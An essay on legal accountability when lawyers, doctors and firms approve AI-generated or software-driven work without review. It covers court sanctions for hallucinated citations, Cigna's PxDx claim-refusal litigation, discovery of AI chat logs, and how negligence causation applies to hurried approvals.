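The judge thought the chats and messages were largely clear without further explanation. They show what Lawyer A asked, when, and which warnings appeared in the replies, but not whether Lawyer A opened the legislation website in another window. The judge assumed that Lawyer A had not, because the alternative was worse. Someone who had read the real rule and filed the letter anyway could hardly have believed it.

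The judge thought the April chats might be an attempt to create "a cover story". But Lawyer A had also typed that they did not want to mislead, and may have been trying to find the basis for the program's quotation without realising that there was none. Even a complete record of prompts and outputs did not settle whether Lawyer A had been honest.

The two supervisors' reviews are recorded in much less detail, in a few short messages. "Good to go" is no better evidence of what Cottee read than a click on an approval button would be. The court learned how little the supervisors had checked mainly because they admitted it.

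### What happened to the lawyers

The judge accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead the court, but held that both should have checked the quotation. Almost a year earlier, Sharp (2025) had ruled in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who rely on other people's AI research must check it too. The published judgment is a public admonishment of Poulton, Cottee and the firm.

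He called Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling" and considered contempt of court proceedings. He decided they would be disproportionate because the harm was limited, Lawyer A was inexperienced and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, was better placed to investigate. He also did not name Lawyer A, because fairness would have required hearing from them first and the case had already taken enough of the court's time.

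Pinsent Masons had reported itself to the SRA without naming Lawyer A, who then wrote to the regulator to identify themself. The judge ordered the firm to send the SRA his judgment within two working days. He left the SRA to decide whether any of the three had broken its code of conduct, and asked it to examine whether Lawyer A had honestly believed the two letters. The clients lost little, because new solicitors obtained their transfer order on 8 May and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs.

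The judge therefore directed his harshest criticism at someone the public cannot identify, while the two people who had trusted that person were named. Bingham writes in *Don't get caught out by AI hallucinations* that such cases need proper penalties. The judge suggested that a truthful reply and an apology in April might have ended the matter once the firm had covered its clients' costs. On that view, the lawyers were in trouble less for the invented rule than for their explanation when the court asked about it.

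Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the judgment "sent a shiver down the spines of many law firm leaders". They had reason to worry, because Pinsent Masons had done much of what firms are supposed to do. Its policy warned of hallucinations and required a suitably qualified person to check client work produced with AI, and two such people approved the first letter.

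### The client who signed and the lawyer who filed

In *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, decided on 30 December 2025, the chain consisted of a lawyer and his client. Dr Pauliah was suing the medical centre, which had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. To show that there were facts worth trying, his side filed a declaration, a written statement he had signed under penalty of perjury. It ran to more than 40 single-spaced pages and quoted deposition testimony, some of which the witnesses had never given.

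At a hearing, the two men blamed each other. The lawyer, Begley, said each had drafted about half of the declaration. His client, Pauliah, said he had written two or three paragraphs. eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case* (2026) quotes the order, in which Judge Carlton Reeves called Pauliah's claim "preposterous". Pauliah eventually admitted that he had used generative AI for at least part of the declaration and had not reviewed it before signing. Begley accepted that he had a duty to review whatever his client prepared.

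Begley had taken the depositions himself and had the transcripts, so the judge found his failure to notice the problem "hard to fathom", according to Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts*. He only needed to compare the quotations with the transcripts, which he could do without consulting an expert or understanding how the AI system worked.

A client may assume that his lawyer will correct a draft before filing it, and a lawyer may assume that a client who signs under penalty of perjury has read what he is signing. The judge accepted neither assumption as an excuse. He ordered Begley, the lawyer, to pay the other side's lawyers $4,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, and Pauliah, the client, to pay them $1,000. Kothari's *When AI makes the wrong call* quotes the judge's reason for ordering the client to pay as well: Begley's duty to review the declaration "does not absolve Dr. Pauliah".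 The opposing lawyers had spent 40.4 hours, worth $8,570, finding and answering the false material, so the two payments covered less than 60% of that cost.

This approach addresses one worry about shared review, that adding people to a chain will leave nobody responsible. The judge held each person responsible for his own missing check. The sanctions could not establish who had written which paragraph, but the judge did not need to know that to impose them.

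### A check left to a paralegal

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided in July 2026, a California appeal court considered whether a lawyer may rely on a paralegal to check AI-generated citations. The lawyer, Floyd, had used generative AI to add material to a brief during breaks in another trial. The brief contained invented quotations, including one attributed to the California Supreme Court. Eugene Volokh reproduces the court's account of what went wrong in his coverage of the ruling for Reason.

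Floyd said he had asked his paralegal to verify the additions. She said she had verified every source in an earlier draft and, after "a brief exchange", believed he had checked the sources added later himself. As with the letter in *Cork*, the text changed after someone had checked it. Each deferred completely to the other on the new material, so by the arithmetic above, every error in it would have got through. Her careful work on the earlier draft may even have made the brief seem safer than it was.

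The court held that the plan would have been wrong even if it had worked. Guidance from the State Bar of California requires a lawyer to review AI output before submitting it to a court, and Floyd never intended to read the cases or have another lawyer read them. The court ordered him to pay $1,500. He had also waited more than three months after learning of the problem before withdrawing the false statements.

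A paralegal can check whether a quotation appears in a judgment, and might well have caught these. But it takes legal judgement to recognise that a real quotation comes from a case that does not support the argument. The ruling also lets firms use a paralegal's check in addition to a lawyer's. The court evidently did not look down on paralegals, since the same decision reversed a trial judge's refusal to award fees for their work, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees*.

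Floyd had a warning much like Poulton's. He had researched the same issue in the trial court without finding these quotations, which stated exactly the proposition he wanted. The appeal court thought this should have been "a red flag". A lawyer who has failed to find something should probably be more suspicious when an AI system produces it, although the natural reaction is relief.

The duty to read came from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the California Court of Appeal (2025) said that the responsible attorney must have "personally read and verified" every citation in a court filing. In that case, 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The opposing lawyer could also have reviewed them, but he told the Daily Journal that he had been too busy with his own briefs to think of checking the other side's citations. The court fined the lawyer who filed the brief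 $10,000 but refused to make him pay his opponent's fees. WisBlawg (2025) describes this as a new risk for lawyers who fail to detect an opponent's fake citations. If opponents read more sceptically as a result, their check will be unusually independent, because they benefit from finding errors in the brief.

### Trust meant for a colleague's research

Poulton knew that Lawyer A sometimes used AI, but neither Poulton nor Cottee knew that Lawyer A had used it on this application. The judge accepted that they might have expected a qualified solicitor to quote a statute only after finding the words in a reliable source. When a colleague quotes a rule, the reader normally assumes that somebody has seen it. That assumption is usually safe with human research, since few lawyers would invent the text of a statute.

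In *Withers v City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, each side had an out-of-state lawyer who needed a local lawyer to sponsor her appearance in federal court. Both out-of-state lawyers used AI and cited cases that do not exist. Both local lawyers' signatures appeared on the briefs, although neither had reviewed them or knew that AI was involved.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026 describes slightly different failures by the two local lawyers. Shauncey Ridgeway received drafts from her co-counsel and discussed their substance with her, but did not check the citations. Mark McClinton's signature was a review in name only, because he had not received the filings in advance and did not know they were coming. He had previously let his co-counsel add his signature to documents he had not read, and he accepted that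 she could reasonably have thought she still had permission.

Judge Sharion Aycock found that the local lawyers had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. She removed them from the case and fined them $1,000 each. She found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith, fined them $2,500 and $3,500, and barred them from appearing in the district for two years. She referred all four to their state bars. Their clients had 60 days to find new lawyers. The judge called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

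The arithmetic helps explain why undisclosed AI use does so much damage. A supervisor who defers three times in four lets 16 errors in 100 through if her colleague has checked the draft. If the colleague has passed on AI output unread, all 100 errors reach the supervisor, and she lets 80 through. She is equally careful in both cases, but in the second she gives unchecked work the trust that suits checked work.

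Supervisors who know that junior colleagues use AI have less and less reason to assume that a quotation came from a book. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi who commented on *Withers* for News From The States, thinks no lawyer can now credibly claim to be unaware of the risk of hallucinated citations. Mullen likewise thought the court's query about the missing words should have alerted Poulton that AI might have been used. In a Nevada case from December 2025, a lawyer told the court that his paralegal had used AI to produce the five false authorities in his filings (*AI Sanction Cases Archive*, 2025). The judge struck out his briefs and ordered him to pay the other side's costs.

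Knowing that AI was used is not enough either. Floyd had used it himself, and the false quotations still reached the court because of a misunderstanding about who had checked them. Mullen thought that supervisors should require junior lawyers to report both whether they used AI and whether they checked what it produced. Lawyer A's email of 20 March mentioned neither. If it had said that the quotation came from an AI program and that nobody had yet looked up the rule, Poulton would have had a good reason to read the rule.

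## Approval in bulk, and who answers for the organisation

Either supervisor in *Cork* could have opened the insolvency rule and read it in a few minutes. Some organisations' approval processes don't leave reviewers time for even that. Suppose the warehouse lawyer's firm sends one partner 960 AI-drafted reports a day. In an eight-hour day she has thirty seconds for each, so she can give only nominal reviews, however able and conscientious she is. A client would learn very little by asking her what she checked in one of them, and more by asking whoever decided to send her that many.

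### How Cigna refused claims

The American health insurer Cigna has become the main test of such a process. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", and allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

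At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for two months. One medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she worked on them full time, she had less than ten seconds for each.

Dr Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on cutting costs, developed the system with his team more than a decade ago. Refusing a claim on medical grounds normally took a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by simply paying for cheap tests. Muney's team drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared the codes on each bill with the list and sent the mismatches to a medical director, who signed the refusals in batches. "We literally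 click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that fifty refusals took about ten seconds. Each month the medical directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

A 2014 Cigna presentation shows how the savings worked. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and its officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per refusal. If reviewing and refusing a claim in the usual way cost a few hundred dollars, it would have cost more than it saved.

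Muney defended the design, telling ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of healthcare. For tests that cost a few hundred dollars, this is a reasonable argument for letting software decide openly, but not for putting a doctor's signature on the letter.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of those letters about a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer finally decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Review by a doctor did not guarantee a sensible answer, but the appeals gave him reasons he could challenge. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

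### Cigna's account

On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for about fifty low-cost tests and procedures. Patients have already been treated, so nobody goes without care. The system automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, a physician reviews the mismatched claims individually and receives no more than fifty at a time.

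Several patients sued Cigna in 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal.

The allegation is about the remaining 6%, so the 94% figure does not refute it. The plaintiffs also allege much larger batches, of hundreds or thousands of claims, but the main dispute is over what the doctor did with each batch. Muney's comments on this point are awkward for Cigna. In its request to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) relied on his explanation in an article that the system identified claims the company had a right to refuse, but in the same article he said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

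In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It is one in the ordinary sense, because it sorts claims by fixed rules. But it is not a generative model, so it cannot hallucinate, and anyone with the list could predict how it will treat a claim. This gives Cigna a better defence than a company using a chatbot would have. Its doctors could say that they exercised their medical judgement once, when they wrote the coverage policies, and that the software only applied it.

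The case is still relevant to AI output because it concerns whether a professional who signs a machine's result has made the decision. The answer does not depend on how the machine reached the result. If a signature does not count as a decision when the machine applies a list that doctors approved, it is unlikely to count as one when a language model has written an opinion that no doctor has seen before.

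### The March 2025 ruling

The plaintiffs sued mainly under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, which requires the people running a plan to follow its terms. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because its medical directors used PxDx.

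Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also let a claim proceed under California law, which allows only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

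The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had worked as fast as alleged. He also dismissed much of the case, including the claim for unpaid benefits. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that this claim failed because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He gave them a chance to amend the complaint, but they did not do so.

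Three of the six plaintiffs dropped out, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is still named. A Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had not handled their claims, since Cigna sends a particular letter after a PxDx refusal and had not sent them one. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but they had no evidence to contradict her. Patients who want to challenge a bulk process may therefore need the company's own records to prove that their claims went through it.

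The surviving ERISA claim avoids a difficulty that defeats many negligence claims. In *Bolitho*, the doctor's failure to attend made no legal difference because she would not have treated the boy anyway. The Cigna plaintiffs do not have to show that a careful doctor would have approved payment, because if the plan promised that a doctor would decide and no doctor did, that is itself a breach. They may not get much money for it, though. The judge held that they could at least seek an order making Cigna change its process, and left open whether they could also recover what Cigna had saved.

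By 24 August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, had served notice to depose the company on 23 topics and had also asked to question ten individuals. They were sharing depositions with *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a similar case in Connecticut, so that each Cigna witness would testify only once. The last company witness was due to testify from 13 to 15 October if the judge approved a short extension. The judge had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent everyone whose claims PxDx had refused, and trial was set for 30 November 2027.

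### Questioning a company

An ordinary deposition tests one person's memory. An official who used ChatGPT to review grants, for example, can be asked only what she knows, and "I don't remember" may be a complete and honest answer. Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party question the organisation instead, through a corporate representative. It works in five steps:

1. The party sends the organisation a notice that describes the topics in reasonable detail.
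2. The two sides discuss the topics, and the organisation can object to any that are too broad or that seek privileged advice.
3. The organisation chooses one or more people to speak for it. They need not have taken part in the events. Cigna chose two for its 23 topics.
4. The organisation prepares them with everything it knows or can reasonably find out, which usually means reading files and interviewing staff.
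5. They answer under oath on the organisation's behalf.

The fourth step makes the rule valuable. A representative who says "I don't know" about a listed topic may show that the company did not prepare properly, and a judge can impose sanctions or order the company to send someone better prepared. The company also can't easily let each employee blame another department, because it has to give one account. That account is evidence against the company, although in most courts the company can still contradict it at trial if it has a good explanation.

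The topics need careful drafting, because a broad one such as "the use of PxDx" would invite an objection and a vague answer. A better topic is "the information that the screen displayed to a medical director before approval of a batch", which has a definite answer that somebody at the company can find.

| What the plaintiffs might ask | Who or what could supply the answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the diagnoses on the list, and on what evidence? | The team that wrote it, and its papers |
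| What could a doctor see before signing a batch? | The software and its designers |
| What did managers tell doctors to check? | Training material and instructions |
| Did anyone set targets for speed? | Scorecards, emails and managers |
| How long was each batch open? | System logs |
| Why did the doctor agree that this patient did not need this test? | The doctor, if she formed a reason |

A prepared representative could answer every question but the last. She could report that the diagnosis code was not on the list, but that is the software's reason for flagging the claim. If the doctor refused fifty claims without reading them, preparation won't uncover the doctor's reason for refusing the twenty-third. If the doctor did read it, she is unlikely to remember it among tens of thousands of others.

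The company may supply a reason anyway. Its lawyers help prepare the representative, who might testify that medical directors "would have considered" the coverage policy. The opposing lawyer can then ask who told the representative this, and whether that person had reviewed the claim. The second letter in *Cork* went wrong in much the same way, when a supervisor asked for an account of research that nobody had done.

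The Cigna plaintiffs are trying to prove that no doctor decided their claims, so the lack of a reason could be the best evidence they get. A company that has searched its records and questioned its staff, and still cannot name anyone who considered a claim, has come close to conceding that no doctor decided it.

The rule also shifts attention from the signer to the people who designed the process. A medical director who refused 60,000 claims in a month did not choose the batch size, the scorecard or the number of colleagues. A former executive told ProPublica that the team thought the idea might fall into "a legal gray zone" and sent it to Cigna's lawyers, who approved it. The plaintiffs can ask about the design, but probably not about the lawyers' advice unless Cigna relies on it in its defence.

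Documents can reveal the same design choices. UnitedHealth has had to turn over internal information in a lawsuit over its nH Predict algorithm, as the industry critic Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

### When users have to hand over their chats

With a generative system, the prompt and output records are among the most revealing documents. American federal courts treat them much like other documents, so a party can demand them if they are relevant to a claim or defence and the burden is proportionate to the case, unless they are protected.

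*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. The *work product* doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepared because of an actual or expected lawsuit. A judge can still order disclosure of some of this material if the other side badly needs it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere.

Neither would help the warehouse lawyer much. Any privilege in the chats that produced the lease report belongs to her client, who is suing her. She also wrote the prompts for a property purchase, not a lawsuit. A medical director who asked a chatbot whether a patient needed a scan would be in a similar position, since she was doing her ordinary job.

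The recent disputes concern people who used AI to prepare for litigation. Two federal judges reached opposite results on the same day, 10 February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The defendant had used Claude to prepare documents outlining his possible defences, and later gave them to his lawyers. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports the judge's reasoning that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on what users typed and share it with others, including the government. He also found that the documents were not work product, because no lawyer had told the defendant to prepare them.

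In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti protected the ChatGPT prompts and outputs of a woman who was suing without a lawyer. He treated them as her own preparation for the case, according to Wilson Elser's *Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection*. She had not given up the protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons", as quoted in Paul, Weiss's *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.

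The National Law Review reads *Heppner* narrowly, as a decision about consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction. On that reading, a lawyer who uses a business version of an AI tool with strict confidentiality terms faces much less risk. *Warner* seems to me the better approach to work product in civil cases, where the federal rule expressly protects what parties prepare for themselves.

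Neither ruling protects the AI chats that professionals have in their everyday work. If the client sues the warehouse lawyer and she asks an AI system to help with her defence, she may be able to keep those chats private. Her chats from the afternoon when she approved the report are still exposed, because they are part of the events in dispute.

### Auditing an AI reviewer

Companies also use AI to decide which documents they must give an opponent in a lawsuit, and courts have started to rule on whether the opponent may inspect that process. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings it would use to narrow down its files, and disclosed that a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR would review the results, according to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established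 Discovery Principles* (2026). The tool made the final decision on whether each document was relevant enough to hand over, and people then checked samples of its decisions.

The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to stop filtering by keyword before the AI review. They also asked for its error rate, the number of people checking the tool and an estimate of *elusion*, the share of rejected documents that were relevant. Even a low elusion rate can matter. If the tool rejects a million documents and 1% of them are relevant, the plaintiffs never see 10,000 documents they should have had.

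On 30 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the parties' agreed protocol required. Courts also disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for evidence about how the other side looked for evidence. A party that wants an audit must first point to a specific deficiency, but the plaintiffs had only speculated.

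This puts the plaintiffs in an awkward position, because the missing documents would be the best proof that documents are missing. They could still find other evidence, such as an email replying to a message LinkedIn never produced, or a witness's mention of a report that nobody has seen. Without a requirement like this, every case could turn into a second lawsuit about search methods.

Two days later, another judge in the same district ruled the opposite way on a related request. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, the company had used older software that learns from documents reviewers have already sorted. The judge ordered Uber to produce a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked not relevant. Berman and colleagues think the agreed protocol in *Schulte* may explain the difference. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR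 Workflow as TAR* cautions that *Schulte* binds no other court.

The ruling also did not settle whether LinkedIn would have to disclose its prompts or the tool's written output. For each document, Relativity aiR produces a score, a rationale and an argument against its own conclusion. This is more explanation than most human reviewers leave, but it is not evidence that anyone read the rationale or agreed with it.

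*Schulte* would be little help to a company whose AI-assisted work is the subject of the lawsuit. LinkedIn's tool only helped find evidence about an alleged monopoly. The Cigna plaintiffs are suing over PxDx, so questions about its design are central to their case. A problem like the one in *Schulte* could still arise in the Cigna case, because the parties agreed to let software help select the documents that Cigna produced.

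### Disclosure and working methods

Supporters of disclosure can point to *Cork*, where the judge used the junior lawyer's chats to work out what had happened. Disclosure can also help a careful signer, because a chat in which she challenged the draft is good evidence that she checked it. If signers could choose which chats to disclose, they would presumably choose the flattering ones.

On the other hand, a lawyer's prompts can expose what she fears about a case and which arguments she has abandoned. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) compares them to searches on the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. Those searches can also reveal strategy, but courts did not hold that lawyers gave up privilege by running them on another company's computers. Chats may also contain other clients' secrets, but a judge can protect these by reading the chats privately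 first or letting the firm black out passages.

I worry more about the effect on reviewers. A reviewer who expects an opponent to read her chats may stop asking the AI system awkward questions about a draft. She ought to ask "Are you sure about 2034?", but the question will look terrible if she accepts a bad answer. Some reviewers would check less, or check where the firm keeps no record.

Even so, I think the other side should normally be able to see the chats that produced or tested the disputed work. Without them, a client may have no way to find out whether anybody reviewed it. Chats that prepare for the lawsuit deserve the same protection as a lawyer's notes. Companies will try to extend that protection to ordinary chats, for instance by sending routine prompts through the legal department and labelling them all as preparation for litigation. Courts have dealt with the same tactic in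 accident reports by asking whether the business would have created the document anyway. An insurer that uses a chatbot to decide claims would have written those prompts even if nobody sued.

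## How negligence law and juries treat a hurried approval

Suppose the client who bought the warehouse can prove, from the approval log, the chats and the lawyer's testimony, that the lawyer approved the report without reading it. That establishes a breach of duty, but the client must still show that a proper review would have made a difference. How hard that is depends largely on what kind of error the AI system made.

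### The view that there is no gap

Many English lawyers think AI has created no gap in liability law. The fullest version of this view is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 130-page legal statement on unintended harm. The taskforce is an industry-led body that explains how English law probably applies to new technology. It released the final text on 7 July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

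The main conclusion of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's (UKJT) legal statement is that victims of AI errors already have remedies in contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and liability stays with the user. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) lists allegations that a professional might face, including choosing an unsuitable model and failing to validate its output. In one of the statement's examples, a barrister who leaves invented cases in a court submission has breached the duty of care and may be in contempt.

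The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, though Mills & Reeve expect it to influence judges. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, this is meant to cover an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and a user's limited control over the result. These are much the same features that make AI output hard to check. Even if the taskforce is right that the law always provides someone to sue, a client may find it very difficult to win.

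*Ayinde* (2025), the High Court ruling on lawyers who rely on other people's AI research, supports the taskforce. Sharp compared AI research with the work of a trainee solicitor or an internet search, which a lawyer must also check against authoritative sources. In the case, a homeless man had challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed his case. In the written grounds, his barrister cited a nonexistent decision, *El Gendi*, with a reference number that belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had a duty to house him during the review, although the Housing Act provides only that it "may" do so. A reader could have found the first mistake by looking up the reference number, and the second by reading the subsection of the Act that the grounds cited.

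*Elden v HMRC* (2026) applied similar reasoning to accountants. Gary Elden was appealing against tax bills, including a capital gains charge of about £189,000 on a flat. The First-tier Tribunal's *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) recounts that the tax authority asked the tribunal to end his appeal without a full hearing because he had repeatedly missed deadlines. His chartered accountants opposed this in a written argument that cited five cases. The cases were real, but the AI-generated summaries of them were wrong or misleading, and nobody had checked them properly. According to CMS, the judge treated this use of AI as "professional incompetence". Ross Martin's *Accountants misuse of AI in FTT case* reports that the accountants admitted using AI only after they had seen the draft judgment, and attributed the errors to last-minute editing under "acute time pressure". They were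 describing a hurried approval, and the explanation did not help them.

### Sanctions without a loss

Neither *Ayinde* nor *Elden* was a client's claim for lost money. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, called this an area "where few cases have reached the courts" when he presented the taskforce's statement, according to the Law Gazette. Most decisions so far are sanctions or criticism by judges, as in *Cork v Smith*.

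In *Elden* the judge refused to end the appeal, so the taxpayer's case continued despite the bad summaries. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) concerns an even smaller dispute, about the return of some goods. The appellant's solicitors filed three documents with incorrect citations, which the judge suspected came from AI. He had already allowed her appeal in part when he held a separate hearing about the documents.

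*Ayinde* describes one sanction that comes closer to compensation. A *wasted costs order* makes a lawyer pay costs caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. Causation is easy to show here because the costs come mostly from the hours the opponent spent looking for the false cases. The order covers only costs from the proceedings, so it does not compensate a buyer who owns an empty warehouse.

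With so few negligence claims to go on, lawyers are looking to the sanctions cases for guidance. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, for example, treats a 2026 immigration ruling about false authorities as a sign of how courts will probably handle negligence claims. The ruling seems a fair guide to breach, since a judge who calls an unchecked filing incompetent is unlikely to call it competent when the client sues. But it doesn't show how courts will decide whether the failure to check caused the client's loss, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* expects causation and evidence to be central to disputes about AI.

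### Would a careful review have found it?

In English law, a claimant must prove both breach and causation on the *balance of probabilities*, meaning that each is more than 50% likely. If the claimant does, the court treats both as certain and awards damages for the whole loss; otherwise, it awards nothing.

Suppose a careful review would have found a particular error 40% of the time. The lawyer did not review the report, the error reached the client, and the client lost $1 million. The client would more likely than not have lost the money anyway, so the claim fails even though the lawyer was plainly careless. If a careful review would have found the error 70% of the time, the client would recover the full $1 million. The table shows the outcomes for 100 clients in each position, and what each would receive if courts awarded damages in proportion to the chance that a careful review would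 have found the error.

| Chance that a careful review finds the error | Clients it would have saved, out of 100 | Clients who recover the full $1 million | Payment to each client under a proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40 | 0 | $400,000 |
| 70% | 70 | 100 | $700,000 |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | $950,000 |

If a proper review had a 40% chance of catching the error, careless reviewers cost 40 of every 100 clients $1 million each and pay none of them. If the chance was 70%, they pay even the 30 clients whom a review would not have saved. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore biased against clients whose advisers failed to look for errors that are hard to find, not against clients in general. AI systems that write fluently and cite real sources tend to leave errors of that kind.

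A reviewer who glances at the draft is even less likely to be held liable than these figures suggest. Suppose a hurried look catches 30% of errors, and a careful review would catch the same ones plus another 30%. Out of 100 errors, the hurried reviewer misses 70, and a careful review would have caught 30 of those. A client whose report contains one of the 70 therefore has a 43% chance that care would have helped. That is below 50%, so the claim fails, even though a careful review catches most errors. If the reviewer had not looked at all, the chance would have been 60% and the claim would have succeeded. The glance lowers the chance because it removes the easy errors, so the clients who still have a complaint are those whose reports contain the hard ones. In general, if *c* is the share of errors that a careful review catches and *h* the share that a hurried one catches, the chance that care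 would have caught an error the hurried reviewer missed is (*c* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

Judges will seldom have percentages as neat as these, and English judges have been reluctant to use figures about a population to decide what happened to one person. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) discusses *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), in which the court had to decide whether statistics linking a contraceptive pill to heart and circulatory disease could prove causation. One test it considered was whether the pill had doubled the risk. Applied to reviews, that test gives the same threshold as the balance of probabilities, because skipping a careful review that stops half of all errors doubles the number that reach clients. In a lawsuit over the lease, though, the court would rely on expert testimony rather than the average share of errors lawyers catch.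 The expert would say that a property lawyer looks for a clause letting the tenant leave early before almost anything else, and the judge would conclude that a careful reviewer would have found it.

### Paying for a lost chance

A court could avoid the all-or-nothing threshold at 50% by compensating the client for the lost chance itself. The House of Lords refused to do this for patients in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987) and *Gregg v Scott* (2005). In *Hotson*, a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's injured hip. The trial judge found a 75% probability that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of his damages. The House of Lords overturned the award. In *Gregg*, a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost by three votes to two.

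Clients of lawyers can do better when their loss depends partly on what an outsider would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal distinguished this from what the client would have done. The warehouse buyer must prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have tried to renegotiate if it had known about the tenant's right to leave. But it need only show a real chance that the seller, who is outside the case, would have cut the price, and a 40% chance brings 40% of the money.

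This probably does not help with the review itself. Because the lawyer is the defendant, a court would decide on the balance of probabilities what she would have noticed, as the House of Lords did with the absent doctor in *Bolitho*. There may be an exception for work that she should have sent to someone else. If she ought to have hired an independent hydrogeologist for the groundwater pages, the client could argue that he is a third party and claim for the lost chance that he would have spotted the error.

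American states differ on whether plaintiffs can recover damages for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts let a family recover for a patient's lost chance of surviving stomach cancer, which the jury had put at 37.5%. The court limited its ruling to medical malpractice. Texas rejects such claims even in malpractice cases.

The other ways around the problem are narrow. The taskforce expanded its discussion of *material contribution* between its draft and final statements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Under that doctrine, a defendant whose fault contributed to a harm can be liable even if other causes contributed too. Berz thinks the exceptional rules on causation are not a general solution for complicated technology, and that any broad change would probably need legislation. A client who paid for a review and did not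 get one can sue for breach of contract without proving a loss, but without a loss the damages will usually be nominal.

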